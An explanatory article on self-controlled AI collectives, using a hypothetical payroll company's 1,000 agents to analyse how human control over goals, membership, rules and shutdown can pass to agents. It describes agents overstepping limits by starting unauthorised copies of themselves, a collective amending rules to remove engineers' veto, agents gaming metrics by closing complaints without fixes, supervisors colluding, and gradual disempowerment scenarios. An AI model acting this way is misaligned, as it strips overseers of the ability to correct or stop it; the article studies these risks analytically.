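# Self-controlled AI collectives and the removal of outside control from distributed AI systems

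## What is a self-controlled AI collective?

A distributed AI system consists of many agents, often on separate machines, that each do part of a task and exchange information about it. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, other software or machines. Computer scientists have studied distributed AI systems since the 1970s under the name "distributed artificial intelligence". Because they studied groups, they borrowed ideas from sociology, economics and management, while other AI researchers borrowed from psychology. People ordinarily set a distributed AI system's goals, watch what it does, correct it and can switch it off.

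A self-controlled AI collective is a group of agents that holds those powers itself. "Collective" means that the group's behaviour depends on how its members interact as well as on how each one is designed. "Self-controlled" refers to who has final authority over the group, not to how intelligent the agents are. A group can be self-controlled in some respects while people still control it in others.

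### A thousand agents and twelve engineers

A hypothetical company sells payroll software that 1,000 agents maintain. Some agents read customers' complaints and turn them into tasks. Others write code changes, test them, release them to customers or watch the servers for faults. A program called an orchestrator assigns tasks to the agents and gathers the results. The company's twelve engineers decide what the software is for, pay for the computers, hold the passwords and can shut down any agent.

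Twelve engineers cannot read everything that 1,000 agents write, so they run a separate program that checks every change against limits they set and stops the responsible agent when a change breaks one. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) describes arrangements of this kind, in which supervisory agents sit between human operators and working agents, evaluate the workers' output, flag anomalies and can suspend the work. Outside control includes both what the engineers do themselves and what such supervising software does for them.

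Supervising software counts as outside control only while some person can inspect it, change its limits and replace it. According to the same paper, supervisory models share a substrate with the agents they monitor, so they can inherit the same biases, and supervisors that conform to each other's judgments may fail together or even collude. The company's diagrams would still show such a supervisor outside the collective, but the engineers would be getting less independent supervision than the diagrams suggest.

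### What it takes to be in control

Whether twelve engineers control 1,000 agents depends on what control means. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that people who write about losing control of AI rarely define control first. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably, where a goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that someone desires. Honest lottery players don't control the result, because they cannot win reliably. The goal must also not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise, which will come whatever anyone does.

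They call whatever sets the goals an entity, and whatever the entity uses to achieve them a system. In the example, the company is the entity, and its system consists of the agents, the orchestrator and the supervising software. The two can overlap, and a system can contain other entities. A delivery company's system, for instance, includes drivers, who have goals of their own. A collective that was only a system for others becomes self-controlled when it starts to set its own goals and has the means to reach them.

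The first of four requirements for control is that the entity can set goals and keep changing them. For example, engineers who wanted faster payroll runs in the spring may want fewer errors by the autumn. If they can no longer change the goal, they have lost some control, no matter how well the agents perform.

The second requirement is a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. The engineers learn from the supervising software that a release has miscalculated overtime, decide to withdraw it, and do so. Each part depends on the others, so the engineers can't correct the fault if they never hear of it or if their command has no effect. Chin and colleagues add, from early cybernetics, that whoever decides needs a good model of what they are trying to influence in order to predict what an intervention will do.

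Third, the system needs a wide enough variety of responses to deal with the situations it faces, a condition that goes back to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A heating system fails this condition if its boiler is too weak for a blizzard, or if its thermostat reads the temperature only once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will in fact do. For example, if the engineers have permission to halt any agent but would never dare halt the release agents in the week when wages go out, their effective variety is smaller than their list of permissions.

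The last requirement is that sub-goals align with the goal above them and with each other. An agent whose task is to close complaints quickly may close them without fixing the fault, which works against the company's purpose. An agent that speeds up releases and an agent that keeps the servers stable may conflict even though each serves the company. Sub-goals need to be compatible only where they interact, so a delivery company doesn't need to care whether one of its drivers wants to learn the guitar. But enforcing alignment has a drawback, because every restriction on a subordinate removes some responses that might have been useful. A company that permits its agents only ten kinds of change will have few surprises, but its agents may be unable to fix an outage that requires a different kind.

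Handing over work is therefore not in itself a loss of control. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. Chin and colleagues express this with a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and returns "yes" when the system gives a good chance of reaching the goal. An entity is in control of *g* if it has some *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. It can be in control of *g* but not of *h*, even when *h* is a sub-goal of *g*, so any claim about control has to specify who is in control and at what level. The payroll company, for example, may well control whether wages arrive on time without controlling which agent edits which file.

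Some social theorists would reject the whole approach. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that nobody can command a complex social system from outside; an outsider can only disturb it and see how it responds. If that were true of AI collectives too, outside control would always have been an illusion, and there would be none to lose. The reply is that watching how a system works and shaping the conditions around it, which these theorists recommend instead, is itself a way of setting goals and reaching them. That seems right, but people must still judge case by case what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", so two careful observers could disagree about whether the company controls its software.

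Most writers on the subject use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues are more concerned with people losing the ability to bring about the things they care about, such as a dependable supply of food. Either loss can happen without the other. If the engineers' commands no longer affect the agents but wages still arrive correctly, the company has lost control of its AI system, though the outcome has not yet suffered. If every agent obeys every command but the agents release changes so fast that nobody can find the one that underpays night-shift workers, the company still controls the AI system but has lost control of the outcome, and no agent has gained anything by it. Chin and colleagues give the real example of courts that receive floods of AI-generated fake evidence, which weakens the courts without putting any AI system in charge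 of them.

Self-control is primarily a property of the AI system. Whether wages still arrive on time is a separate but related question, because control requires that an entity be able to reset its goals. A company does not meet this requirement if its agents keep delivering what it wanted last year and it cannot make them deliver anything else.

### Seven powers

"Control" is too coarse a word for following how authority moves from the engineers to the agents, and it helps to break outside control into seven powers:

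1. setting goals, such as what the software should do and for whom;
2. admitting members, which includes deciding whether an agent may start copies of itself;
3. assigning work;
4. judging results, for instance whether a change is good enough to release;
5. supplying resources: money, computing time, passwords and access to other systems;
6. changing the rules under which all the rest happens;
7. correcting or stopping the system.

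This list is one way to divide the subject for this discussion, and others would work. Several of its items have counterparts in *Self-governing systems* (Pitt, Mertzani and Ober, 2025), which lists eight things that the rules of a self-governing group should specify. These include whom the group admits and excludes, how it changes its own rules while running, how it monitors compliance and settles disputes, and how it behaves towards outside authorities. The paper does not list resources separately, but a list for software should, because an agent cannot run without a computer that somebody pays for.

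### From approval of every change to no override

The seven powers do not have to change hands together. The table shows who holds each power at each of the payroll company's five stages. The stages illustrate the vocabulary and are not a forecast. A real company might skip some or stop at one for good.

| Power | 1. Engineers approve every change | 2. Engineers watch | 3. Engineers see exceptions | 4. Agents write the rules | 5. No outsider can override |
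|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers in outline, agents in detail | Agents |
| Admitting members | Engineers | Engineers | Agents, up to a cap | Agents | Agents |
| Assigning work | Engineers, through the orchestrator | Orchestrator, on the engineers' settings | Agents | Agents | Agents |
| Judging results | Engineers | Supervising software and engineers | Supervising software | Agents | Agents |
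| Supplying resources | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers | Agents |
| Changing the rules | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers | Agents, subject to the engineers' veto | Agents |
| Correcting or stopping | Engineers | Engineers and supervising software | Engineers and supervising software | Engineers | Agents |

At the first stage, nothing reaches a customer until an engineer approves it. Engineers and regulators call this having a human in the loop. At the second stage, changes go out automatically while an engineer watches and can reverse them, which is called having a human on the loop. The supervising software now does much of the checking, but it applies limits that the engineers wrote, so outsiders still hold all seven powers.

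In stage three, the agents themselves hold some of the powers for the first time. They pick tasks from a shared list instead of waiting for the orchestrator, and they may start new agents up to a cap on the total. The engineers look only at what the supervising software flags. They do far less than before, but on Chin and colleagues' account they may still fully control the goals they care about.

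By stage four, the agents review each other's changes, rewrite their own working rules, and maintain the supervising software along with everything else at the company. The supervising software still runs and produces reports, but the engineers no longer control it, so it no longer counts as outside control. The engineers still control the general goal and the budget, and they can veto new rules or shut the whole system down.

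At stage five, people lose those too. The collective pays for its servers out of customers' fees, and no person has a working password or veto. The owners may have arranged this through a contract meant to keep the payroll service running if the company went bankrupt, but the collective holds the same powers however it got them.

A single collective can be at different stages for different tasks. In the payroll example, the agents might correct spelling at stage three but touch the tax calculation only at stage one. Liu and Xu (2025) recommend something similar in *Human-controllable AI*. AI systems may decide routine matters, such as data entry, on their own, and may propose decisions under human supervision for tasks of moderate risk. In high-risk work, they should only assist while a person decides. Liu and Xu also want people to keep the power to define goals and the final say over crucial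 choices, which rules out stage five.

They also require that a human decision actually determine the outcome. If a doctor overrules a diagnostic program but the program's design prevents the correction from taking effect, the doctor has only formal authority. The same may be true of the engineers' veto at stage four. As long as the engineers' decisions match the agents', nobody can tell whether the veto works. That becomes clear only when they conflict and one side's decision prevails. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that oversight can be lost gradually and without any signal. A company could then have reached stage five while its documents still place it at stage four.

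"No outsider" also has to be taken literally. If a thief stole the passwords and directed the 1,000 agents himself, the company would lose control, but the collective would still be under outside control. Pitt and colleagues raise the same point when they ask whether an AI system inside a group works for the people in it or as a proxy for others elsewhere. Many AI systems that appear to have escaped their owners might actually be under someone else's control.

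### Decentralised does not mean self-controlled

A system is decentralised if it has no central controller inside it, and self-controlled if nothing outside controls it. People often confuse the two, probably because a system with no centre sounds like one that nobody controls. A system can have either property, both or neither, and the payroll company could be an example of any of the four.

At stage one the system is centralised because a single orchestrator hands out all the work, and it is under outside control because the engineers approve the results. If the orchestrator is removed and the agents choose tasks from a shared list, each adjusting to what the others have taken, the system becomes decentralised. But it is no more self-controlled than before, because the engineers still write the goals, pay the bills and can switch every agent off.

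This second case resembles what political scientists call a "polycentric" system. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom used the term for systems with many centres of decision that act independently under one overarching set of rules, as McGinnis (2020) explains in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*. For example, a metropolitan area with dozens of separate authorities can be polycentric and still be subject to a national constitution. A system can be polycentric regardless of who wrote its overarching rules.

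A collective can also be both self-controlled and centralised. Suppose that one of the 1,000 agents has come to hold all the passwords, gives orders to the other 999, and takes orders from nobody. The collective is centralised because one agent runs it, and self-controlled because that agent is a member. Pitt and colleagues state that rule by one, by a few and by many all count as self-government, and that a group falls outside the definition only when it leaves its decisions to an authority beyond the group. Finally, the collective is both decentralised and self-controlled if the agents settle every question by vote, with no leading agent and no engineer able to reverse the result.

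A company might remove the orchestrator to make a system faster or more reliable, and its engineers can quickly reverse that choice if they still hold the other powers. Someone who treats every decentralised design as a step towards self-control will therefore worry about the wrong systems and overlook hierarchies with an AI agent at the top.

### Rules for the work and rules about the rules

One of the seven powers is changing the rules, and rules exist at different levels. *Sustaining the Commons*, a textbook in the Ostrom tradition, gives examples ranging from traffic rules to the constitutional rules on who can become president. *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework* describes three levels in Elinor Ostrom's scheme: constitutional, policy and operational. Only two are needed here: operational rules, which set how members do the work, and constitutional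 rules, which set who may change the rules and how.

For the payroll agents, "no change goes out until its tests have passed" is an operational rule, while "only the engineers may alter the rules for releases" is a constitutional one. Pitt and colleagues call a group self-governing only if it makes both operational and constitutional decisions, so a collective that ran its daily work without help but could not change the rules it worked under would not qualify.

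Transferring constitutional rules matters more than transferring operational ones because it is harder to reverse. Suppose the engineers hand over only operational rules, and the agents drop the overnight tests to save computing time. If the engineers dislike the result, they can restore the rule, having lost some nights of testing. But if they hand over the rule about who may alter rules, the agents can amend that rule itself, and their first amendment might remove the engineers' veto. If it does, every other power in the list can pass to the agents without the engineers' agreement, and the engineers have no rule left to appeal to. That amendment, perhaps a single line in a permissions file, would take the company from stage four to close to stage five.

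Even then, the collective is not fully self-controlled, because the engineers still pay for the servers. Pitt and colleagues stress that the rules of a self-governing group are conventional, meaning that members can break them, unlike physical laws. Software can have both conventional rules and constraints that work more like physical laws. An agent might ignore the instruction "Agents should not edit the tax module", but lacking the password would usually prevent it from making the edit. The constitutional question for a company is therefore which agents have permission to change permissions, and who could still cut the power if they misused it.

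The line between the levels may not hold for long. McGinnis defines governance as making, carrying out, interpreting and reforming the rules of a group, and whoever carries out a rule every day also interprets it. If the agents alone decide what counts as a passed test, the engineers' rule about tests loses much of its content even if nobody amends it. An organisation can gradually lose constitutional power through operational work that it has stopped checking. This qualifies the argument but does not overturn it, because while the engineers keep the power to change the rules, they can at least respond once they notice.

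Complete freedom to change its rules may not be good for the collective either. Pitt and colleagues cite the observation that letting a system change its own rules without restriction tends to produce contradictions and paradoxes, and they want collectives to govern themselves within guardrails. But an AI collective is not wholly self-controlled if outsiders can enforce its guardrails, and if only the agents can enforce them, the agents can presumably also remove them.

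A collective that no outsider could override might be self-controlled without being self-governing as the Ostroms or Pitt and colleagues understand the term. The Ostroms studied people, and McGinnis says their method assumes that individual humans construct institutions. Pitt and colleagues are mainly interested in the rights that people would keep in groups they share with AI. They require that members join voluntarily and be able to leave, and they deny that present AI has a will at all. The payroll agents never joined voluntarily in this sense.

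### When the group is itself an agent

Saying that "the collective" sets goals or holds a veto treats 1,000 agents as one thing. Sometimes this is only a manner of speaking, but the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave conditions under which a group is itself an agent in their book *Group Agency* (2011). *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) restates them. An intentional agent has states that represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and it can act on its surroundings based on both. A firm, court or university can meet these conditions, but people who happen to be walking down the same street cannot. List also excludes workers on strike, who remain separate agents even though they act together and may share intentions.

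List allows that the members of a group agent may disagree deeply about its direction, provided that an observer still needs to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does. He also draws on formal results showing that a group can hold a view that most of its members, or even all of them, do not hold. Suppose three agents review a release for speed, security and accuracy, and it goes out only if it passes on all three. The first agent faults only the speed, the second only the security, and the third only the accuracy. When they vote on each point separately, every point passes by two votes to one and the release goes out, even though each agent would have stopped it if asked alone. The group's decision could not have been predicted from the members' opinions about whether the release should go out.

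*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test, based on behaviour alone, for whether 1,000 agents have become one agent in this sense. The test starts with a causal model of the separate agents, in which each agent's policy responds to the policies of the others. An agent is rational with respect to a utility function *U* if its policy maximises the expected value of *U* whatever the others do. Rationality alone would make anything an agent, because every policy is equally good when *U* is constant. A non-trivial agent must therefore also behave differently in at least two situations. The test then replaces the whole group with a single decision-maker that has a single utility function. If this simpler model still captures the causal relations in the detailed one, the group counts as a collective agent.

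Their example is a common machine learning design that joins an actor and a critic. The actor chooses an action *a*, and the world returns a reward *r*. The critic chooses a function *q* that forecasts the reward as *y* = *q*(*a*). The actor's payoff is the forecast *y*, and the critic's payoff depends on a loss ℓ(*y*, *r*) that compares the forecast with the actual reward. Neither part tries to maximise *r*, but together they behave, in effect, as one agent that does. Something similar could happen at the payroll company if coding agents earned credit for pleasing reviewers and reviewing agents earned credit for predicting complaints. Together they would work to reduce complaints, although no agent had that aim.

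On this approach, a collective agent needs no leader and no common objective among its members. Jørgensen and colleagues regard that as a safety problem, since simple agents might form a "super-agent" that nobody intended, with goals and abilities that none of its members has. The worry is related to the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, on which general intelligence could first appear in a network of narrower systems. Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim to have captured everything philosophers mean by agency. List, for example, requires more. He thinks a group is probably an agent if it can be usefully interpreted as one, but what makes it an agent is that it really has states such as beliefs and goals. He would presumably want to know where the payroll collective's beliefs and goals were, perhaps in the shared task list and the rules the agents had written.

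Coordination alone does little to show that a group meets either standard. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) examines a group of AI agents that worked through a shared message board, developed conventions and official roles there, and issued instructions in the name of a collective interest, but it does not claim that the group met every condition of corporate agency. It also cautions against looking for a ringleader, because one agent coordinated much of the work but was not the project's sole author.

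Group agency and self-control are separate properties. At stage two, the payroll collective might already act as one agent, much as a subsidiary does under its parent company, while the engineers hold all seven powers. Self-control, however, requires some group agency. If the engineers' passwords failed and the agents had no way to settle disagreements, they might spend their days reversing each other's changes. The company would have lost control, but the system would be uncontrolled rather than self-controlled, because the collective could not set a goal and reach it. To control itself, a collective needs some process, whether voting, command or habit, that turns the activity of many agents into goals the group can pursue, and having such a process amounts to at least a thin form of group agency.

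A self-controlled AI collective does not need to be conscious. As *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out, List and Pettit's standard example of an agent is a simple robot, and many AI systems seem to meet their definition immediately. List treats whether AI could be conscious as a separate and very hypothetical question, which bears on what people might owe such a system. Chin and colleagues likewise count an AI system as an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, just as a corporation can "want" profit without feeling anything.

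A self-controlled collective also need not be hostile. The agents at stage five may keep paying everyone's wages correctly for years and fully agree with the twelve engineers about what the software is for. They would still be self-controlled, because they would not have to change anything if the engineers changed their minds.

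## Why is outside control removed?

The payroll company's twelve engineers start with all seven powers, and they can lose them without anyone attacking the company. They may deliberately hand some over because the agents have done well. They may stop using others because each check now seems too slow or too expensive. The agents may also begin to exercise a power that nobody gave them. All three can happen at once in the same company, but they differ in who could reverse them and how hard that would be.

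### Handing over control on purpose

People usually stop requiring approvals because a system has a good record. An engineer who has approved 300 of an agent's changes without finding a fault will probably wonder whether she needs to read the next one. Some researchers have formalized this approach in staged schemes, in which a system is given more freedom if it performs well.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) sets out such a scheme for self-driving laboratories, where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. At Level 0, people run the laboratory and AI only advises. At Level 1, a person approves each step, and at Level 2, the AI system acts while a person watches continuously. These two levels resemble the payroll company's first two stages. At Level 3, the system works alone within strict limits while a person stands by. At Level 4, it works alone for long periods with periodic oversight. Level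 5 is full independence, which the paper describes as a theoretical endpoint that current AI and regulation do not allow.

To move from Level 2 to Level 3, a laboratory needs an incident-free history long enough to support its safety claims statistically, "typically hundreds of successful operations". After an incident or a breach of its limits, the system automatically drops to a lower level, and it cannot advance again until people have found the root cause and verified the fix.

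The limits matter as much as the record. *Safe-SDL* calls them an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions under which a system is meant to work. Engineers write the domain as a set of constraints *c*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ 0 on the laboratory's state *x*, which includes temperatures, pressures and the positions of robot arms. For example, if *c*₁(*x*) is the reactor's temperature minus its permitted maximum, the constraint holds as long as the reactor stays at or below that maximum. A separate program, the safety kernel, simulates each plan and checks it against the constraints before any robot moves. In one case the paper describes, an AI planner wanted to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicted a dangerous jump in temperature, so the kernel rejected the plan, and the planner then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. Nobody had to approve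 the plan, but it still had to stay within limits that people had written.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes four stages for agents in business. Assisted agents make recommendations and people decide. Collaborative agents plan and carry out work jointly with people. Under supervised autonomy, agents do limited tasks alone while people review the work and take over difficult cases. Under governed autonomy, agents have more freedom within rules that people set and can audit. Agents move up by demonstrating reliability, alignment and operational safety, but the framework sets no numerical threshold for any of these. Nobody has yet validated it in a real deployment, and Cheng and colleagues leave groups of coordinated agents to future work. The payroll company could therefore use it to decide whether one agent deserves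 more freedom, but would find little in it about 1,000 agents working together.

Neither scheme recommends self-control. Even under governed autonomy, people write the policies, keep the records and can roll back an agent's actions. A company that followed either scheme would reach roughly the payroll company's third stage, where the engineers see only exceptions. To go further, it would have to give agents the power to change the rules, and a good record of doing the work is weak evidence that they would write good rules.

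Most organisations seem to be far from that point. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including telecommunications, defence, car making, banking and government. A human in the loop was the default throughout the sample. Many interviewees expected to move to a human on the loop, but few had done so, and nobody described an organisation where people only set goals and limits and AI otherwise worked with little supervision. A consultant on underwater vehicles expected people to stay in the loop at first and the organisation to take them out gradually as its confidence grew.

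Other interviewees had reasons to stay in the loop that had little to do with the agents' record. One bank's policy requires human approval for all its AI systems. A defence practitioner said that national law makes people responsible for lethal decisions whatever the technology can do, and he expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict. The researchers chose the eighteen interviewees for variety and experience, so the study cannot show what share of companies has moved to a human on the loop. It also records what senior people said about their organisations in spring 2026, which may differ from what their engineers did.

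### What a clean record proves

The strength of the evidence from hundreds of successful operations depends on how much work the system will do next. If each run independently has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. For *n* clean runs, the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

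If the payroll agents take 10,000 actions a day, a 1% failure rate means about 100 failures a day. The agents may never fail, but 300 clean runs are too few to rule out 100 daily failures with the usual degree of confidence. The company would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the upper bound to one failure a day.

A fast system does not necessarily earn trust quickly. The agents could complete 30,000 runs in three days, but these would not be 30,000 independent tests, because copies of one model would do all the work under one month's tax rules. Suppose a record of 300 runs consists of ten jobs, each repeated thirty times, and all thirty repeats of a job succeed or fail together. The record then contains only ten independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 26%.

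The company must also notice the failures. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that produced an unexpected byproduct along with the intended compound. Both had the same mass-to-charge ratio, so a standard test did not at first tell them apart. The system continued as if the step had succeeded and ended up with a complex mixture. Anyone counting successes before the error was found would have included that step.

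How the company counts clean runs also matters. Suppose it promotes the agents after 300 clean runs in a row and restarts the count after each failure. Agents that fail 1% of the time would reach the target after about 1,900 runs on average, which is less than five hours' work at 10,000 actions a day. Almost any system will eventually pass if it is allowed to keep trying. *Safe-SDL* guards against this by requiring a root cause and a verified correction before the system can advance again, but that works only if people have found the real cause.

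For rare and serious failures, a clean record may take too long to collect. Bosch and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who works on driver-assistance software with a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. To support that figure from a clean record alone, a manufacturer would need about 300 million hours without a failure. Driving day and night, one car would take about 34,000 years to log those hours. Ten thousand cars would take more than three years, and the manufacturer would probably have changed the software long before then. The practitioner said that assurance methods lag several steps behind deployment.

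All of these calculations assume that future runs will resemble past ones, so the bound no longer holds when the number of agents changes. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500, so a record from the small group leaves most of those pairs untested. *Agentic Digital Twins* (Burr, Enzer and colleagues, 2026) cites research on electric cars that each charge when electricity is cheapest. Every charger works as designed, but together they can create peaks in demand that destabilise the grid, a problem that thousands of tests on one charger would not have revealed.

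New tasks have the same effect. The underwater-vehicle consultant told Bosch and colleagues about engineers who gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. In a test environment, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency shutdown. Its earlier record was genuine but came from a different task.

The bound can also stop holding when the agents' partners change, even if the agents themselves don't. Burr and colleagues imagine several fleets of self-driving vehicles that each follow fixed, tested rules. One fleet changes lanes to avoid congestion, another treats the lane changes as an obstruction and brakes, and a traffic jam forms with nothing blocking the road. They write the distribution of situations on the road as *D*(*θ*₁, …, *θ*ₙ), where each *θ* is one system's settings. Changing any *θ* can change the situations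 all the others face. If the payroll company connects its agents to a new bank's agents, it should therefore start a new count for any work that involves the bank.

The engineers can reverse a deliberate handover by restoring the approval rule, if they still have the power to change rules and still employ people who can judge the work. Early on, this causes little more than some delay. But at two minutes per action, approving 10,000 actions takes about 330 hours, which is a full day's work for more than forty engineers, and the company has twelve. It could still require approval for the riskiest actions and check a sample of the rest, or slow the agents down, but by then its customers may expect the faster service.

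### When every check looks too expensive

People can also lose control without deciding to give it up. They drop one check at a time, each for a reason that seems sensible, and may never consider the combined effect.

Sometimes speed alone is enough reason to remove outside control. *Safe-SDL* discusses flash Joule heating, a way of making materials that reaches more than 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. No one could intervene in time, so designers have to build the protection into the equipment. In software, people could still check each change, but they fall behind. Several practitioners in Bosch and colleagues' study said that AI generates code quickly and people validate it slowly. At one national government's digital service, about 94% of the development staff used generative AI daily while the organisation was still writing its policies.

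Human review that can't keep up with a system may continue only as a formality, and *Safe-SDL* warns that this could happen to human oversight of faster laboratories. An engineer who has no time to read the requests and approves them all prevents no errors, but the company still pays a salary and waits for each approval. A manager who then removes the approval step can truthfully report that nothing got worse, because the step stopped being useful when the engineer no longer had time to read.

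Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that competition and dependence can carry this process much further. In their account, companies that let AI guide their decisions outpace those that do not, which leaves the slower ones little choice but to follow. Once AI sets the pace, people need more AI to keep up. The payroll company, for instance, might buy reviewing agents because its coding agents write more code than people can read. The reviewing agents would let the coding agents work faster, and the company would then need agents to manage both.

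In the next part of the argument, essential services come to rely on automated processes, and people lose the skills they would need to take over. Switching the agents off would do more harm with each year of reliance, much as switching off a power grid would now do enormous harm. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to armies, since a force without AI would be no match for one that had it. On this account, AI systems gain effective control without seizing it. Other writers extend this concern to whole societies and call it "gradual disempowerment".

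Hendrycks and colleagues argue for this sequence but do not measure it. Interviews by Bosch and colleagues offer some support for its early steps. A practitioner in financial analytics said that senior engineers become more productive with AI, while junior engineers, who lack the understanding to check its output, become less effective. The practitioner at the bank had seen employees hand their core thinking to AI and lose the ability to evaluate the results. These are a few people's impressions, but they fit the claim that reliance on AI weakens the skills needed to end that reliance. It remains a conjecture that whole economies will later reach a point where switching the agents off would do too much harm for anyone to do it.

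The bank also shows that competition does not always remove outside control. It deliberately accepts that its rule on human approval limits what it gains from AI, in exchange for lower risk. It can probably keep this rule because its rivals face similar regulators. Competition should therefore weaken control fastest where neither customers nor the law insist on it. However, the defence practitioner's remark about wartime law suggests that legal protection may fail when the pressure to remove control is greatest.

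### From consulting a model to living by its measurements

Burr and colleagues explain in more detail how humans might lose control. They study digital twins, which are computer models of physical systems, such as factories or road networks, that receive data from the systems they represent. They classify digital twins by where decisions are made, how tightly the twin and the physical system are connected, and how far the model can change itself. They then describe a six-step path as an example of how humans could gradually lose control.

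| Step | What happens | Status, according to Burr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | People or outside software consult a fixed model and decide for themselves | Exists |
| 2. Adaptive monitor | An outside controller relies on a model that keeps learning from live data | Emerging in manufacturing and autonomous vehicles |
| 3. Active steering | The twin adjusts the physical system by itself | Exists or is emerging |
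| 4. Symbiotic | Behaviour arises from several connected systems, and no single part decides | Achievable with near-term technology |
| 5. Governor | The twin also shapes what people measure and what counts as good performance | Achievable with current technology, with some early signs |
| 6. Reconstructive assemblage | Many systems continually redefine themselves and each other | Science fiction |

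The search for efficiency drives the early steps, while the cost of integration slows them. Later steps face harder technical barriers and may need a crisis or an institutional failure to overcome people's resistance. Burr and colleagues see early signs of the fifth step in software that manages workers through its own performance measures, and in Singapore's road pricing, which adjusts tolls to shape traffic.

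The governor step could make control erode in a way that is hard to notice. Burr and colleagues explain it with the theory of performative prediction, which studies models that change what they predict. Deploying a model with settings *θ* produces a distribution of data *D*(*θ*), because people respond to the model. Settings *θ*\* are "performatively stable" if they minimise the model's expected error, or risk, on the data that they themselves produce:

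*θ*\* ∈ arg min over *θ* of Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*\*))

Suppose a city's traffic software optimises for speed and the city rebuilds its roads to suit it. The data will keep showing that the software works well, and a planner who wants walkable streets will find few figures to support the case. The city council could still have full legal power to change the goal but lack the evidence that would lead it to do so.

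The six steps are illustrations, and Burr and colleagues do not follow any single twin through all of them. They call for long-term studies of how such lock-in happens. Decisions spread across several systems at the fourth step but return to one system at the fifth, so the path does not lead steadily towards decentralisation. The path also leaves out who pays for the system and who can switch it off, so a twin at the third step may still be under outside control.

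Burr and colleagues stress that the progression is not inevitable. Designers could let a model develop new ideas but leave decisions to people and connect the model only loosely to the physical system. They could also let many systems interact but keep each model fixed, so that people can at least audit the individual models. The electric-car example shows that fixed, well-understood components can still behave badly together, so auditing them individually has limits.

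### When distance rules out approval

Sometimes a fast outside check was never possible. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, depending on where the planets are. If a signal took 20 minutes each way, a rover that waited for approval of every movement could make at most 36 movements a day. During a landing, the descent takes about seven minutes, so the spacecraft has often landed or crashed before Earth receives the signal that the descent has begun.

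Seawater causes a similar problem because it blocks most radio signals. The energy companies that hired the underwater-vehicle consultant wanted a vehicle that would leave, complete its mission and come back after an operator pressed a button. He told Bosch and colleagues that his team had to break this vision down into about 250 parts and take each one seriously.

Distance prevents mission controllers from correcting the rover quickly, but they keep most of their other powers. They still choose where it goes, send it new software and decide whether the mission has succeeded. They can control it more tightly by accepting a slower rover or sending people closer, but both options have major drawbacks.

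Erosion on Earth is harder for one company to reverse. If the payroll company restores its checks, its service slows down while its competitors stay fast. A regulator, or an industry agreement that companies actually keep, could reduce this disadvantage by requiring the same checks of everyone, though service would be slower and new reviewers would need training. Burr and colleagues regard a loose connection as fairly easy to restore, but they think some later changes may be irreversible in practice because organisations and infrastructure have been rearranged around the system. If the last employee who could run the payroll without the agents left five years ago, the company will need to train a replacement before it can safely switch the agents off. Regular practice at running the payroll by hand would reduce the training needed, though it would look wasteful in most years.

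### Powers that nobody granted

Agents may also take up a power that outside controllers had neither decided to give them nor stopped using. Suppose the engineers let the payroll agents start servers for testing. An agent with a long backlog starts copies of itself on those servers, and the copies take tasks from the shared list. The engineers never meant to let agents admit new members to the collective. If other agents then send work to the copies, the collective is also assigning work outside the engineers' arrangements.

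Agents can remove outside control only if their technical access exceeds their authority and the extra power helps them complete a task. A long backlog is enough of a motive, even if they have no desire for power or independence. They must also be able to keep using the new power, so an agent that deletes the wrong file once has made an error but has not acquired one of the seven powers.

Whether such a case counts as erosion depends on what the engineers knew. If they discover the copies and leave them running because the backlog has shrunk, they have begun to tolerate the arrangement, and after a year it may be indistinguishable from a policy. The best-known evidence on whether real agents have taken up powers in this way is the July 2026 attack by a group of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unplanned group behaviour can also be useful, which is why DARPA,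 the US defence department's research agency, is interested in controlled emergence.

Whoever still controls the resources that the agents depend on can take away a power that nobody granted, but only after someone notices it. If the engineers find the copies on the first day, they can delete them and narrow the permission in an afternoon. Cleaning up after six months would take more work than setting narrower permissions from the start, because the engineers would have to trace every task the copies performed and every password they used, and might have to halt the payroll in the meantime. If some copies were running on another company's machines, the engineers would also need that company's help.

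## How do people lose sight of what a collective is doing?

Engineers can take back a power that agents have gained only if they know the agents have it. To keep track of a single AI system, engineers test it before release, monitor and log it while it runs, ask for explanations of its decisions, and trace responsibility when something goes wrong. All four methods work less well when many systems interact.

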